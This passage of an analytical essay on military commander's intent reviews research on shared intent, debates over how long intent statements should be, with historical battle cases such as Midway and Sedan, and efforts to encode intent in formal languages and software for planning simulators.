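They use the three factors to criticise the idea, popular in the early 2000s, that soldiers will organise themselves if a computer network gives them all the same accurate information. They argue that its advocates assume the people on the network already share principles, can reason equally well and are equally committed. A working network could show the lieutenant and his headquarters the same map of the roadblock, but he still would not know from it what he may offer the militia.

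Pigeau and McCann combine the factors in a table that a commander can use to assess her subordinates. They rate each factor as maximally or minimally present, which gives eight combinations. In shortened form, these are:

| Shared knowledge | Comparable reasoning ability | Shared commitment | Prospects for common intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | The best |
| High | High | Low | Wasted potential, possibly a leadership problem |
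| High | Low | High | Some, with very detailed plans and explanations |
| High | Low | Low | Poor; needs leadership and detailed plans |
| Low | High | High | Good if people share guiding principles; otherwise they may choose unacceptable solutions |
| Low | High | Low | Little; needs leadership and very detailed explicit intent |
| Low | Low | High | Dangerous; zeal may lead to chaos and unacceptable solutions |
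| Low | Low | Low | The worst |

Suppose the commander of the relief force receives a platoon of able and eager soldiers who know little about the mission. According to the fifth row, she should spend time explaining the aim, and can then expect good results if the platoon already shares her principles. If it does not, its ability and eagerness become a risk. Its lieutenant might get the food through by arresting the militia leader's brother and exchanging him for passage, which would amount to taking a hostage.

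If the platoon is just as eager but cannot think a problem through, it falls in the seventh row. Its soldiers know that the food is urgent, so they drive at the barrier while another platoon is negotiating a few hundred metres away. Pigeau and McCann call this combination dangerous, but they say only that soldiers who lack all three qualities have the least potential. More commitment can evidently make matters worse when the other qualities are missing, so a commander cannot simply add up the scores.

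The fifth row also reveals a weakness in the table. Its outcome depends on whether the soldiers share guiding principles, but the table has already counted those principles as part of shared knowledge and rated it low. The shared-knowledge column therefore combines ignorance of the aim with ignorance of the principles, which takes far longer to correct. The middle column has a similar problem. In the text, what matters is whether people reason about equally well, which could be true even if they all reasoned badly, but in the table it is whether they reason well. Pigeau and McCann call the table a cursory example, and a commander who used it would need to separate the two kinds of ignorance, and equal reasoning from good reasoning.

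### What commanders said about their own effort

The chapter's main empirical support for a changing balance comes from Beausang's interviews with 12 Canadian and 12 Swedish senior commanders, all of whom had commanded coalition operations. He asked them to draw a graph of how much effort they would put into making their intent clear over a twelve-month operation. Most drew the early effort as lasting four to six months, with a marked fall towards the end. The graphs differed in how steeply the effort fell, and some commanders saw a need for another burst later.

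Pigeau and McCann take this to mean that the commanders were gaining confidence in how their subordinates interpreted them. They suggest that commanders were learning what their subordinates could do, while subordinates were learning which solutions their commanders would accept. On that reading, the falling line on the graph shows implicit intent gradually replacing explicit intent.

The graphs are consistent with this explanation but cannot establish it, because they do not show what subordinates understood. A commander might also explain less after six months because the operation has become routine or she is tired of explaining. Beausang's commanders named other influences. Stewart quotes Beausang's finding that initiative and trust are "not universally applied" and depend on the situation, the intensity of the conflict and experience, as well as on shared intent.

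Stewart's own interviews include a similar case. An officer who took over a formation at a very sensitive stage of an operation said that he and his staff at first supervised subordinate units closely and occasionally had to intervene. He supervised the units less once he trusted their ability and their grasp of his intent. This is the reason Pigeau and McCann infer from the graphs, but he is only one commander describing his own conduct.

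### Why complete agreement would be a mistake

Pigeau and McCann think complete common intent is impossible because every member of the unit would have to be a clone of the commander, with the same knowledge, principles, reasoning ability and commitment.

Pigeau and McCann add in a note that such a unit would not even be desirable. Its members would co-ordinate their actions, but they might all do the wrong thing together. They would be prone to what the psychologist Irving Janis called groupthink, in which people unconsciously stop looking for alternatives to preserve agreement. People with different backgrounds and skills are more likely to come up with ideas that the commander has not considered. At the roadblock, a platoon of the commander's clones would overlook the path across the fields if she did. Pigeau and McCann conclude that the commander has to balance the conditions for co-ordinated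 action against those for finding the best solution.

This qualification deserves more prominence than a note, because the rest of the chapter treats more common intent as better. It suggests that subordinates should agree closely with the commander about the aim and the limits, but differ from her in how they look for solutions within those limits. The theory measures success by the overlap between whole intents, which does not distinguish agreement about limits from agreement about methods.

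Pigeau and McCann acknowledge that they have only hinted at how the two approaches to co-ordination work, and that they have asserted the three factors "without empirical justification". They offer the framework to provoke debate and experiment. Nobody can say whether three is the right number of factors, or which matters most, until experiments vary each one separately and measure how well units co-ordinate.

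### Moving between tight and loose control

Pigeau and McCann place armies on a spectrum from mostly imposed control to mostly spontaneous co-ordination. Common intent increases towards the spontaneous end, because shared implicit intent grows faster than explicit intent shrinks. They suspect the best position is somewhere in the middle and depends partly on how much risk an army will accept and how many casualties its society will tolerate. Mission command, as they understand it, means moving as far towards freedom as possible without losing efficiency.

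Stewart used this line to explain how an army can temporarily change its position. He proposed that each army has a point of equilibrium, the degree of centralisation that suits its training, structure, culture and equipment. It also has elasticity, the ability to move away from that point and return. He assumed a minimum level of common intent, below which the risk of inappropriate or unco-ordinated action becomes unacceptable. An army may also have a reserve of shared knowledge and experience that the present operation does not require but a different one might. Stewart called this reserve potential implicit intent.

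Stewart then imagined how these quantities would change in three situations. One was a switch from combat to peace support, which requires headquarters to send extra instructions. He thought headquarters could do this only for a limited time, because a headquarters designed to delegate would soon have too much work and its subordinates would lose motivation.

In another situation, a decentralised force is defending its position when the enemy unexpectedly gives it a chance to attack. Its existing orders no longer apply, and the chance will disappear if it waits for new ones. Local commanders draw on the reserve of shared understanding, common intent rises above the minimum again, and they attack. In Stewart's last case, a centralised force has the same opportunity. Its members share little beyond their orders, so even their whole reserve is not enough to reach the minimum, and anything they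 do before new orders arrive is likely to be unco-ordinated or wrong.

He concluded that an army that can delegate can also centralise for a while, but one built on detailed orders cannot suddenly delegate. This conclusion follows largely from his assumption that a centralised force has a small reserve. He defended the assumption by arguing that such armies seldom ask junior officers to reason for themselves, and may not promote those who do. This seems likely, though soldiers in a thoroughly drilled army may share a great deal that would help them in some emergencies but not others.

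Stewart also collected cases in which decentralised armies had centralised control. One commander kept tight control while his force carried out the opening plan of an offensive, then gradually loosened it. In exercises with new digital equipment, commanders who liked to delegate used it to pass on their intent, while those who liked to interfere used it to interfere more. A commander may therefore tighten control because new equipment makes it easier, not because he has judged the risk to be greater.

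A permanent move towards delegation takes much longer. Stewart's example is Slim's army in Burma, where Slim recalled that commanders had to act more on their own and "in time" became flexible and decisive enough to do so. Early in such a change, a force receives fewer instructions but hasn't yet built the shared understanding to replace them. Stewart therefore recommended small steps, taken in peacetime when mistakes do less harm. Delegation also costs more, because an army has to select and train junior officers who can reason for themselves. A country that must conscript a large army in a crisis may have to centralise.

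Stewart's minimum level of common intent is central to this argument, but in 2006 he left its definition to future research. In *The Evolution of Command Approach*, he went a little further by asking how many mistakes an operation can bear. He expected junior officers to make more tactical errors than generals, which he considered acceptable if the errors stayed local and did not undermine the larger objectives. He suggested that a failure rate of 5 per cent might be tolerable in one campaign and 49 per cent in a war of national survival, while a sensitive peacekeeping mission might require 99 per cent confidence. The figures are illustrations, not estimates from data. They imply that the lieutenant at the roadblock should have less freedom than he would in a desperate war, even if he is equally capable in both and knows the road better than anyone at headquarters.

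## How much a commander should put in writing

Training and custom may settle what a subordinate must not do, but the commander still has to decide what to put in each order. Some soldiers and researchers want her to state her intent more fully, because a subordinate who loses contact with her will have little else to guide him. Others want her to write less and train with her subordinates more. Both sides can cite the same small study of American orders in support.

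### What American commanders wrote

In the early 1990s, Gary Klein and his colleagues examined 35 intent statements that US Army commanders had written during field exercises at the National Training Center. With the help of seven experienced officers, they identified seven kinds of information that such a statement can contain. These are the higher-level goals behind the mission, the desired outcome, the sequence of the plan, the reasons for the plan, the key decisions, the outcomes to avoid, and any constraints.

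Klein then divided the statements into short blocks, each covering one idea, and assigned each block to one of the seven kinds. Stewart's 2009 article reports that 34 of the 35 statements gave the desired outcome. Only eight gave the higher-level goals, although the US Army expected commanders to understand the plan two levels up. Only five named an outcome to avoid, by a count Stewart gives elsewhere. More than a third of the content described the plan, which an order already sets out separately.

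Suppose a commander writes a statement ordering a captain to take a hill at dawn and describing the three stages of the attack. If a flooded stream makes the second stage impossible, the description no longer helps him. If the statement also explained that the brigade wants the hill because it overlooks a supply road, he would know that he might block the road some other way. People who want fuller statements would add that explanation, and people who want shorter ones would cut the three stages. Klein's figures support both changes, since a statement can be too long and still omit what its reader most needs.

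Klein suggested that the goals may have been missing because no division or corps took part in the exercises, so the commanders had no real higher operation to refer to. His counts also cover only what was written. A captain might have heard the brigade's purpose at a briefing, in which case its absence from the statement did him no harm.

### An order that needs no further messages

The most ambitious argument for fuller statements came from RAND, an American research institute. In *Command Concepts*, Builder, Bankes and Nordin (1999) complained that new technology was flooding commanders with information, and that most theories of C2 treated the commander as someone who merely reacts to it. They wanted to know which messages a commander needs to send and receive.

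Builder and colleagues argued that what matters is the command concept, which they defined as "a vision of a prospective military operation" that informs the commander's decisions during it. If the vision is sound and subordinates have fully absorbed it, the commander has nothing to add once the battle begins and, in the extreme case, could leave before the fighting started without changing the result. Subordinates need to report only what shows that the concept is wrong. They concluded that heavy traffic on the command network during a battle is a sign that the concept has failed.

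A concept that can do this must contain much more than the brief paragraph the US Army asks for. It covers the terrain and weather, the time needed to prepare, and what each level of command must accomplish. It explains what the enemy is trying to do and which signs would confirm or refute this. It also describes the kind of fighting to expect, what evidence would show that the plan is failing, and what to do in that case.

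Builder and colleagues define an ideal command concept for a past battle as a hypothetical statement that would clearly have been enough for subordinate commanders to carry out the responsibilities they actually faced, without exchanging any more information with their superior. The statement has to be sufficient "under the doctrine, training, and common knowledge of the time", so it leaves out implicit intent, which is everything its readers already know and can be relied on to do.

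In Pigeau and McCann's terms, RAND's ideal is the least explicit intent needed to fill the gap between what subordinates already share and what the battle requires. The same words could therefore be ideal for one army and far too short for another. Builder and colleagues take doctrine and training as given so they can concentrate on the commander's ideas, whereas Pigeau and McCann ask how an army acquires that shared background.

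### Six battles as evidence

Builder and colleagues tested the theory against six battles fought between 1940 and 1991. For each battle, they asked whether the commander had a concept, whether it was sound, how fully he expressed it and how well his communications supported it. They then wrote, with hindsight, the statement he ideally should have issued.

The Battle of Midway, in June 1942, fits best. American codebreakers had read enough Japanese naval traffic for Admiral Chester Nimitz, in Hawaii, to know roughly when and from where the Japanese would attack the island. He put this into a detailed plan, had 86 copies made, and sent three aircraft carriers to wait north-east of Midway, on the flank of the approaching Japanese carriers. His fleet sank four Japanese carriers and lost one. During the battle he intervened in his carriers' movements only to warn them that an airman had mistaken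 the invasion force for the main body. His two carrier admirals, Raymond Spruance and Frank Jack Fletcher, already knew this from the plan.

The silence at Midway is weaker evidence for the quality of Nimitz's plan than it appears. The carriers could not answer him without revealing where they were, so they would have sent few messages even if the plan had been poor. The outcome still shows that the admirals could act on the plan without help, which is the more important half of the claim.

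One of Spruance's decisions suggests how much his written orders left to him. On the evening after he helped destroy the Japanese carriers, he turned east because the Japanese were better at fighting at night and he had too few destroyers to protect his ships. The Japanese commander had been hoping for a night battle. The ideal statement that Builder and colleagues composed explicitly warns against night surface actions. The instruction they quote from the real orders is more general. The admirals were to be governed by "calculated risk" and avoid exposing their ships to a superior force unless they could expect to do greater damage. Spruance worked out for himself what this meant at nightfall, and Nimitz had chosen him partly for his judgement.

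At Sedan in May 1940, General Heinz Guderian's armoured corps crossed the river Meuse and broke through the French line. His men had spent months in war games and had rehearsed crossings on similar stretches of river. When one regiment's boats arrived without the engineers who were to operate them, the infantry paddled across without needing an order to do so, because their commander had trained them to use such boats. Guderian's superior then told him to stop and consolidate. Guderian argued, got permission to keep advancing for another 24 hours, and reached the Channel coast within about ten days of the start of the campaign.

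Builder and colleagues describe Guderian's concept inconsistently. In their summary they say that he had not clearly expressed it and relied on doctrine and training, but in the chapter on Sedan they call it well articulated. An editor put the book together from drafts that the three men had been unable to finish, which may explain the discrepancy. Either way, Guderian's success owed a great deal to what his troops knew before they read any order. That success also fits badly with the requirement that each commander's concept be consistent with that of the commander above him, since Guderian won by overriding his superior's concept.

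The other four battles are mainly about whether the commander's idea was right. General Douglas MacArthur's landing at Inchon in Korea worked because he correctly judged that the North Koreans had overextended themselves and would hardly resist there. Field Marshal Bernard Montgomery expressed his plan for Arnhem clearly, but it depended on weak German resistance, and he rejected intelligence that German armour was in the area. The Germans destroyed the British division at the far end of his line of bridges as a fighting force. At Ia Drang in Vietnam, Lieutenant-Colonel Harold Moore had excellent communications but didn't know what the enemy was doing outside his perimeter, and his unit survived through good leadership and training. In the 1991 Gulf War, by contrast, General Norman Schwarzkopf needed reports during the battle. He learned from them that the Iraqis were collapsing faster than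 he had expected, and he sped up his attack.

Six cases can't establish the theory, and Builder and colleagues chose them partly out of personal interest in the battles. They described the work as a first check for obvious refutations. Arnhem shows the limits of a fuller statement of intent, since subordinates who had understood Montgomery's intent perfectly would still have marched into German armour.

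### Writing less and practising more

MCDP 6, the U.S. Marine Corps manual on command and control, says armies can respond to uncertainty in two ways. They can gather more information and issue more detailed orders, or they can accept uncertainty and train people to act in spite of it. The Marine Corps mostly prefers the second, though it would still give detailed direction for technical or procedural tasks. It wants orders to be as short and simple as possible, with subordinates working out the details among themselves.

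Short orders rely on what the Marine Corps calls implicit communication, in which people understand one another while exchanging very little information. If they have shared experiences and a common outlook, a "key phrase or a slight gesture" can sometimes convey more than a detailed order. The commander spends less time drafting messages and passing them on, intermediate headquarters have less to distort, and less is lost if the enemy jams the radios. The Marine Corps still recommends some repetition for clarity, and more of it where people understand one another less well.

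The next chapter of the manual, the U.S. Marine Corps' *Creating Effective Command and Control*, also requires a stated intent, because the task in an order may become obsolete while the reason for it still holds. Without a stated intent, it says, there can be no mission command. Implicit intent comes from a common ethos and repeated practice. The Marine Corps compares units that have it to a basketball team that moves as one, or a jazz band whose players can improvise and stay together. To build it, the Marine Corps wants to keep people in the same units for longer, tolerate mistakes that come from taking action, and keep staffs small, ideally too small to direct everything in detail.

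Keeping units together conflicts with the Marine Corps' desire to be free to assemble temporary groups for particular jobs. The manual leaves commanders to reconcile the two. Casualties also break up familiar teams, so a method that depends on people knowing one another is most fragile in a long, bloody war, though the survivors also get plenty of practice.

In *Implicit Communications* (1996), Harrop, a Marine captain, argues for training people in implicit communication but admits that units with the skill are the exception. One of his examples is a 17-word message to the German general Erwin Rommel from his artillery commander, giving a unit's new position and asking for its mission. This is weak evidence of the deep mutual understanding Harrop sees in it, because the sender was asking for instructions, which implicit communication should make unnecessary. His other example, Trafalgar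 in 1805, is better. Admiral Horatio Nelson had taught his captains how he meant to fight, so he made only three general signals after the battle began, and they went on to win after his death. Builder and colleagues suggest that Nelson's writings before the same battle may come close to an ideal command concept. Nelson evidently both wrote his intent down and built a shared understanding of it, so his example does not support relying on either method alone.

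### The case against the intent paragraph

Lieutenant-Colonel Matthew Rolls goes further in *Commander's Intent Redux* (February 2025), arguing that the Canadian Army should stop teaching officers to write a separate statement of intent. He had earlier proposed reducing the statement to the purpose and the end state, but he now thinks even this is unnecessary because a good order already contains both.

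Rolls complains that most intent paragraphs restate the mission, repeat the plan or string together adjectives. He cites Klein, who examined statements of 21 to 484 words and rarely found the mission's purpose in them. Jim Storr, a retired British officer, had made a similar criticism of intent paragraphs. In *Commander's Intent*, the American captain Joel Dotterer reported that company commanders at a training centre often issued lengthy guidance as their intent. He thought this blurred the line between the intent and the plan and made missions less successful.

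Rolls also argues from history. Army pamphlets of 1939 and 1949 divided an order into information, intention, method, administrative arrangements and intercommunication. "Intention" was a short paragraph that became today's mission statement. Rolls therefore thinks Slim meant the mission when he said he always wrote the intention himself, a remark that British doctrine quotes. A 1991 Canadian manual still had no intent paragraph, but a 2007 one required it. Rolls concludes that commanders fought the great battles of the twentieth century without such paragraphs and did not miss them.

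His evidence about Canadian manuals is good, but his claim about allied doctrine is too broad. The US Army had featured the commander's intent prominently in its doctrine since 1982. The history also supports his argument less than he wants. The British Army that Michael Howard remembered for discouraging initiative had no intent paragraph either, so leaving it out does not produce initiative. A battalion that joined a multinational brigade last month has also not had the time Slim's army had to learn how its commander wants it to fight.

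Rolls offers a sample order to replace the current form. In it, a battle group must seize two river crossings so that another battalion can pass through and continue the main attack. The order gives the brigade's mission and plan, the battle group's mission and purpose, a line on the end state, and a reason for each main company task. A company commander who found his crossing impassable would know from the order why the brigade wanted it. Rolls removes a heading and some repetition but keeps the purpose and puts more of it next to the tasks. His order may contain more usable intent than many of the statements Klein studied.

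Lieutenant-Colonel Jon Cox agreed with Rolls that the army's intent statements were poor but blamed bad writing. He feared that a fixed formula would restrict how commanders express themselves and limit flexibility. Rolls replied that he was recommending good practice, and that commanders could still write the execution paragraph as they liked. Cox's concern about formulas is reasonable, but most young officers write in the form their school teaches, whether or not the rules require it.

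### One expected solution or a boundary

The right length also depends on what an army uses the text for. Stewart compared national armies using Alberts and Hayes's distinction between problem-solving orders, which point to a solution, and problem-bounding orders, which set limits. Alberts and Hayes thought the US Army tended to issue problem-solving orders and the British Army problem-bounding ones, which were often a third as long.

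Stewart looked for evidence of the difference in research on intent statements. He compared Klein's counts from American statements with an Australian survey, in which 76 military personnel rated the importance of Klein's categories, and a British one, in which 103 named the information they would want. Objectives and the desired end state ranked highest in all three. The purpose of the mission ranked third for the Australians and fourth for the British, but seventh in the American statements. Another researcher asked 30 British and 30 American officers whether the task, the purpose or the higher commander's intent mattered most to them. More than 80 per cent of the British chose the intent and none chose the task. Among the Americans, 40 per cent chose the intent and the rest split about equally between the task and the purpose.

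Stewart's explanation is that soldiers with little freedom to choose a method have little need to know the purpose of their task. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. Klein analysed what American officers wrote during exercises, whereas the British and Australian officers gave opinions, and people don't always do what they say is important.

Stewart combined two of Pigeau and McCann's drawings to show what the distinction means for unstated intent. He placed the intent pyramid inside the space of legal, professional and ethical solutions, so that the pyramid contains all the solutions that would satisfy the commander. In a problem-bounding army, a subordinate may choose any part of the pyramid that includes the cap of explicit intent, and the skill lies in knowing the pyramid's limits. In a problem-solving army, he must find the particular slice the commander had in mind, and any other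 slice counts as a mistake even though it is also within her intent.

Stewart adds that some armies would not insist even on the cap. A Prussian major who blundered by following a superior's order protested that he had been taught to treat such orders as the king's own. Prince Frederick Charles is said to have answered that the king had made him a major because he would know "when not to obey his orders". Such an officer could satisfy his commander with a solution drawn entirely from the implicit part of the commander's intent.

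On this account, a sentence about method helps a subordinate who has to find a particular set of solutions, but it can mislead one who only needs to know the limits, because he may take a suggestion for a limit. The RAND test is closer to the American side. Builder and colleagues ask what a commander would have had to tell her subordinates to make their actions conform to her concept, and the natural answer is that she should have told them more. The Marine Corps, though American, tries to leave the choice of method open, so it has more reason to keep orders short.

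Stewart does not call either approach superior, since each suits the people and experience of the army that uses it. Soldiers can also come to want detailed orders, especially when the risks are high. He quotes a general with long experience of multinational forces, who thought that using mission command with people who don't understand it would probably cause chaos. The general believed that coalitions tend towards detailed orders for this reason.

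### Who will read the order

The two camps disagree less than their slogans suggest, because both hold that whether a text is adequate depends on its reader. Builder and colleagues accept that a statement is enough only for readers with a certain doctrine and training. The Marine Corps accepts that a short order works only among people with a common outlook, and Rolls still expects leaders to understand the purpose two levels above them. None of them can therefore give a correct length for an intent statement.

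The practical disagreement is about which readers to plan for. A commander who has trained the same captains for two years can leave out a good deal, and a long statement may make them miss the one thing they don't know. If her force came together last week, a brief statement won't make up for the lack of shared practice, and the RAND checklist is a better guide to what they may be missing. The checklist will still not cover expectations that she has never noticed she holds.

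The commander will not find those expectations by rereading her own order either, because she supplies the missing parts as she reads. Some will appear only when the plan fails and a captain has to choose for himself, so word counts and categories like Klein's cannot settle whether an order was good enough.

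## The view that intent can be written for machines

The soldiers and researchers who argued over the length of an intent statement all assumed that a person would read it. From the mid-2000s, a smaller group of engineers and linguists wanted software to read it too. Armies were passing orders between computer systems, testing plans in simulators and starting to send tasks to robots, but these machines could do little with a paragraph of prose. The group therefore designed formats in which a commander could record intent for a program to process.

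### Why software needs more than prose

Moore, Gustavsson and colleagues complained in *Operations Intent and Effects Model* (2011) that the data models armies used to exchange information often left out intent. Models that included it usually stored it as free text, which machines had great difficulty interpreting. A headquarters could send its commander's intent to an ally's computer, which could store and display the text but could not check a plan against it.

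Even a simple order can be ambiguous to a machine. Armies commonly describe a task by stating who is doing what, where, when and why. In *Conceptual Requirements for Command and Control Languages*, Tolk, Blais and colleagues (2009) pointed out that "where" could mean either the unit's location or the place where the action should happen. If an order names a battery, the task "fire" and a ridge, any gunner knows whether the ridge is the target or the battery's position, but a program needs a rule for deciding, or a separate field for each location.

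Conditions and prohibitions are harder to write for a machine. For a human reader, "Do not cross phase line Alpha" (a line on the map used to co-ordinate units' movement) only qualifies an order, but Tolk and colleagues thought that a machine needs it as a separate task. If an order is to attack once "the logistical situation is sufficient", that condition has to become a threshold for fuel and ammunition. The fuel needed depends on the terrain, the weather and the kind of operation, and the ammunition on the enemy and the soldiers' training. A supply officer allows for these factors even when the order doesn't mention them.

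### A grammar for orders

Battle management language is a formal language for writing orders and reports that are meant to have only one possible reading. Hieb and Schade (2007) proposed a grammar for it in *Formalizing command intent through development of a command and control grammar*. They thought the language had to meet two competing demands. Orders and reports had to be unambiguous so that software could process them automatically, but expressive enough to convey a commander's goals and concept of the operation.

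Hieb and Schade argued that a data model could not meet the second demand. A data model fixes what kinds of fact a database can store, such as a unit and its position, while a grammar fixes how words combine into statements, so even a small vocabulary yields an unlimited number of them. Their grammar is a Lexical Functional Grammar, in which the dictionary entry for each verb lists the other parts that a sentence with that verb needs. A sentence is complete if it contains all of those parts, and coherent if it contains no parts that the verb doesn't allow. Software that applies these principles can check an order to advance before it is sent and reject it if it names no destination.

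The grammar builds on the five questions and adds to them, for example by recording which organisation gave an order. Gustavsson (2009), in *An Operational Decision Support Model using BML*, shows how part of a division's plan looks as data. Per Gustavsson worked for the Swedish defence company Saab, and BML stands for battle management language. With the unit codes written out, three of the tasks are:

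| Who | What | When | Where | Why |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st mechanised brigade | Attacks | On order | Zone | Fix the first enemy regiment |
| 2nd mechanised brigade | Attacks | On order | Zone | Penetrate the second enemy regiment |
| Armoured brigade | Follows the 2nd brigade and takes over its task | On order | Zone | Seize Objective Slam |

Fixing an enemy means holding it in place. The two mechanised brigades have the same entries for what, when and where, so only the last column shows which brigade should pin its opponent down and which should break through. If the 1st brigade's commander found an undefended gap in front of him, he would know from the word "fix" that staying in contact with the enemy regiment mattered more than gaining ground.

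The last column does not give the division's reason for wanting Objective Slam. That reason belongs in the command intent, which has its own rule in the grammar. The rule follows the US Army's 2005 planning manual and provides for an expanded purpose, key tasks and an end state, of which only the end state is compulsory. Nearly all of Klein's American commanders had written an end state, but most had left out the higher purpose, which the grammar makes optional.

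Gustavsson's example of an end state concerns a force that needs Skavsta airport in Sweden. In prose, the commander wants the airport to be operating and usable by his own aircraft, and he wants direct fire, anti-aircraft missiles and mortars to be unable to affect it. The first line of the formal version has these parts, from left to right:

| As written | Meaning |
|---|---|
| [End State] | The line belongs to the end state of the command intent |
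| Status-Report | It has the form of a report on the condition of something |
| own | It concerns the commander's own side |
| status-general | It concerns general condition |
| APOD | The subject is the airport where the force lands people and supplies |
| Operational | The airport is working |
| SKAVSTA airport (X18 Y63) | The place, with map co-ordinates |
| start at Date-Time-5 | The time from which this should be true |
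| Fact | The degree of certainty |
| label-ES2.1 | A name by which other lines can refer to this one |

The line describes the future in the form of a report that a unit might send in, so software can compare the reports that arrive with the ones the commander hoped for.

However, another line translates the sentence about mortars as the absence of any report of mortar fire at the airport from the same time onwards. If enemy mortars were within range but had not fired yet, the formal version would count the end state as achieved, though the commander plainly would not. The translation therefore loses even some of the intent that he stated explicitly.

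### Gustavsson's parts of intent

Gustavsson's Operations Intent and Effects Model places this kind of record in a chain of states, actions and effects. A decision-maker perceives an initial state, forms an intent that represents the desired end state, and issues an order describing actions, effects or both. The actions cause the effects, and the effects produce the end state. A planner can work backwards from the end state to the effects that would produce it, then to the actions that would cause each effect.

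At Skavsta, the required effect is to suppress the mortar fire. Gustavsson lists six ways of achieving this, each with an illustrative likelihood of success:

| Action against the enemy company | By a mechanised infantry company | By two Gripen fighter aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Destroy | 60% | 90% |
| Disrupt | 60% | 20% |
| Divert | 40% | 10% |

Software given only the effect and these figures would send the aircraft to destroy the enemy. Gustavsson therefore added a part to the command intent, called expressives, that describes the commander's style. In the example, the commander's entry for "use of power and force" is "low". Doctrine ranks disrupting and diverting as less violent than destroying. If the software treats the entry as a strict limit, it rules out both options in the top row, and the best remaining choice is for the infantry to disrupt the enemy, with a 60 per cent chance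 of success.

In the example, the single entry "low" changes the plan and reduces the likelihood of success by 30 percentage points, but it doesn't indicate whether the commander would accept that reduction. He might dislike violence in general and still want the aircraft if his supplies depended on the airport. The message also omits the ranking of the three verbs, so the receiver must already have the same doctrine.

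In his doctoral thesis for De Montfort University, *Modelling, Formalising, and Implementing Intent in Command and Control Systems* (2011), Gustavsson complained that existing data models could not represent intent in a form machines could interpret, and that nobody had defined intent in enough detail to fix this. He adopted Klein's seven kinds of information and sorted them into three groups. The initial situation supplies the rationale for the plan. The outcome covers the mission or goal, the end state and the "antigoals", which are results to avoid. The execution covers the sequence of steps, the key decisions and the constraints. None of the official definitions of intent that he surveyed mentioned antigoals, which is consistent with Klein's finding that few commanders wrote them down.

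The eighth part, expressives, covers experience, risk-taking, the use of power and force, diplomacy, ethics, norms, creativity and unorthodox behaviour. Pigeau and McCann would place most of these in the unstated layers of the pyramid, so expressives are the part of the model closest to a field for implicit intent. Commanders can fill them in to describe themselves to others. A staff can also profile a commander by watching him, and use the profile when comparing plans. The staff's profile is more promising for capturing expectations that a commander doesn't know he holds, since he could not enter those himself.

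Implicit intent has no field of its own and could not have one, because anything a commander enters in a field becomes explicit intent by definition. Gustavsson acknowledged in 2009 that command intent might begin as something implicit, "a thought of minds", but for his purposes it had to be explicit before people could collaborate on it. He thus treated implicit intent as intent that nobody has written down yet. This describes a commander's tolerance for risk quite well, but is a much poorer description of the reflex that stops a soldier from shelling a farmhouse.

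He also narrowed the idea of common intent. He regarded intent shared by all participants without discrepancy as an ideal, and replaced it with a "common mission intent" limited to one situation and to the organisations, area and period involved. Participants' other goals may differ. Pigeau and McCann had qualified the idea in similar ways, so the two positions are closer here than their different terms suggest.

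Gustavsson demonstrated his format in existing command systems and simulators, and concluded that these could represent, exchange, display and execute intent. The demonstrations are good evidence that software can process the format, but weaker evidence that intent is shared, because that depends on whether the software carries out an order as the commander meant it. This question became more pressing when Gustavsson and Hieb (2013), in *The Operations Intent and Effects Model*, sought to have both people and automated services interpret the same command intent, because they expected future forces to mix humans and robots.

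### Software that reads the commander's own words

To use a formal grammar, the commander or her staff must learn it and fill in its fields. In *How a machine can understand the command intent*, Schadd, Sternheim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove that work by building a tool that starts from a freely written intent. They expected future AI systems to help plan missions by trying out many possible courses of action in a simulated war game and scoring each one. The right score depends on what the commander wants, and programming this by hand, as was then necessary, took valuable time.

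The tool first analyses the language and grammar of the commander's text to find the relevant information. It then shows her a visual representation of what it found, which the researchers call a back brief, after the army practice in which a subordinate explains an order back to the person who gave it. Finally, it derives a measure of effectiveness, a quantity that a computer can calculate for each simulated plan.

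Schadd and colleagues proposed a numerical measure of how well a machine has understood an intent, and tried the results out on platoon commanders from the Dutch army's 11th Airmobile Brigade. The officers were positively surprised by the level of understanding and appreciated being able to check it. The researchers described the measure of effectiveness as only a first step towards connecting command intent with machine learning. The officers' approval suggests that the tool was usable, but their surprise also depends on how little they had expected. Their opinions cannot show whether a simulator guided by the measure would choose plans they would want to carry out. The article appeared online in 2022, before its 2025 issue, so the tool predates the language models now in use.

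The back brief is probably the most valuable part of the design, because it gives the machine something like the dialogue that Pigeau and McCann think people use to share explicit intent. A commander who sees an arrow pointing at the wrong bridge can correct it at once, but she is less likely to notice that the picture leaves out something she takes for granted.

The measure of effectiveness can omit limits that a human reader would take for granted. Suppose a commander wants a bridge by noon with few casualties, and the measure rewards holding the bridge at noon and deducts points for each soldier lost. A simulator that searches thousands of plans will pick the one with the highest score, which may begin by shelling the houses on the riverbank. A platoon commander given the same two aims would never have considered that plan. The designers could add a fixed penalty for harming civilians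 to every order, but someone would have to think of each such penalty.

A later design allows for this difficulty by dividing the work between software and the commander. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) describes how a unit analyses its mission before planning. Software can extract the specified tasks and the intent of the two commanders above the unit from the text of the higher order. The design leaves inferred tasks to the commander's judgement. These are tasks that the order doesn't mention but that the unit must carry out to achieve the higher commander's intent.

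### What the receiver already has

If most intent goes unstated, a format for stated intent can hold only the smaller part. Defenders of such formats have a good argument that this can be enough, since a message needs to carry only what its receiver lacks. The RAND researchers made the same allowance for readers' common knowledge when they defined an ideal statement. A formal record would therefore fail only if it left out something the machine could not supply.

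Tolk and colleagues make the length of an order depend on the receiver. If the receiver can plan and has its own resources, the "what" of a task can be a single term with no details, which they recognise as the old German *Auftragstaktik*. If the receiver is a robot that cannot plan, the sender may have to break the task down into steps for each vehicle or soldier. They accept that a formal language is "necessarily incomplete", because it cannot dictate how each receiving system will carry out a plan.

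Doctrine and rules of engagement make up much of what an order leaves out. People read them as ordinary text, while simulators contain them as program logic that determines how a unit responds to events. Tolk and colleagues suggested connecting the two with a decision matrix, a table that gives the next task for each combination of current task and event. For example, if a battery is answering one request for fire when another arrives, its next task in the matrix would be to check which has priority. An order could then refer to the matrix without repeating it. Part of the military layer of intent would be available to a machine because it is written down outside the order.

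The reply moves the difficulty from the message to the receiving machine, which must hold the right version of the missing knowledge. Tolk and colleagues warned that two systems may have different rules of engagement for the same situation, so designers have to decide whether the sender names the rules or the receiver follows its own. Otherwise, two machines could respond differently to identical orders, much as officers from different armies do.

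The commander must also know what information the machine has, or she cannot tell what is safe to leave out. With a decision matrix, she could in principle look it up. A language model has learned far more doctrine, history and custom than anyone would put in a matrix, which makes the reply much stronger than it was in 2009. But nobody can read through everything the model has learned, so the commander would have to find out what she can leave out by working with it, as she does with a new captain.

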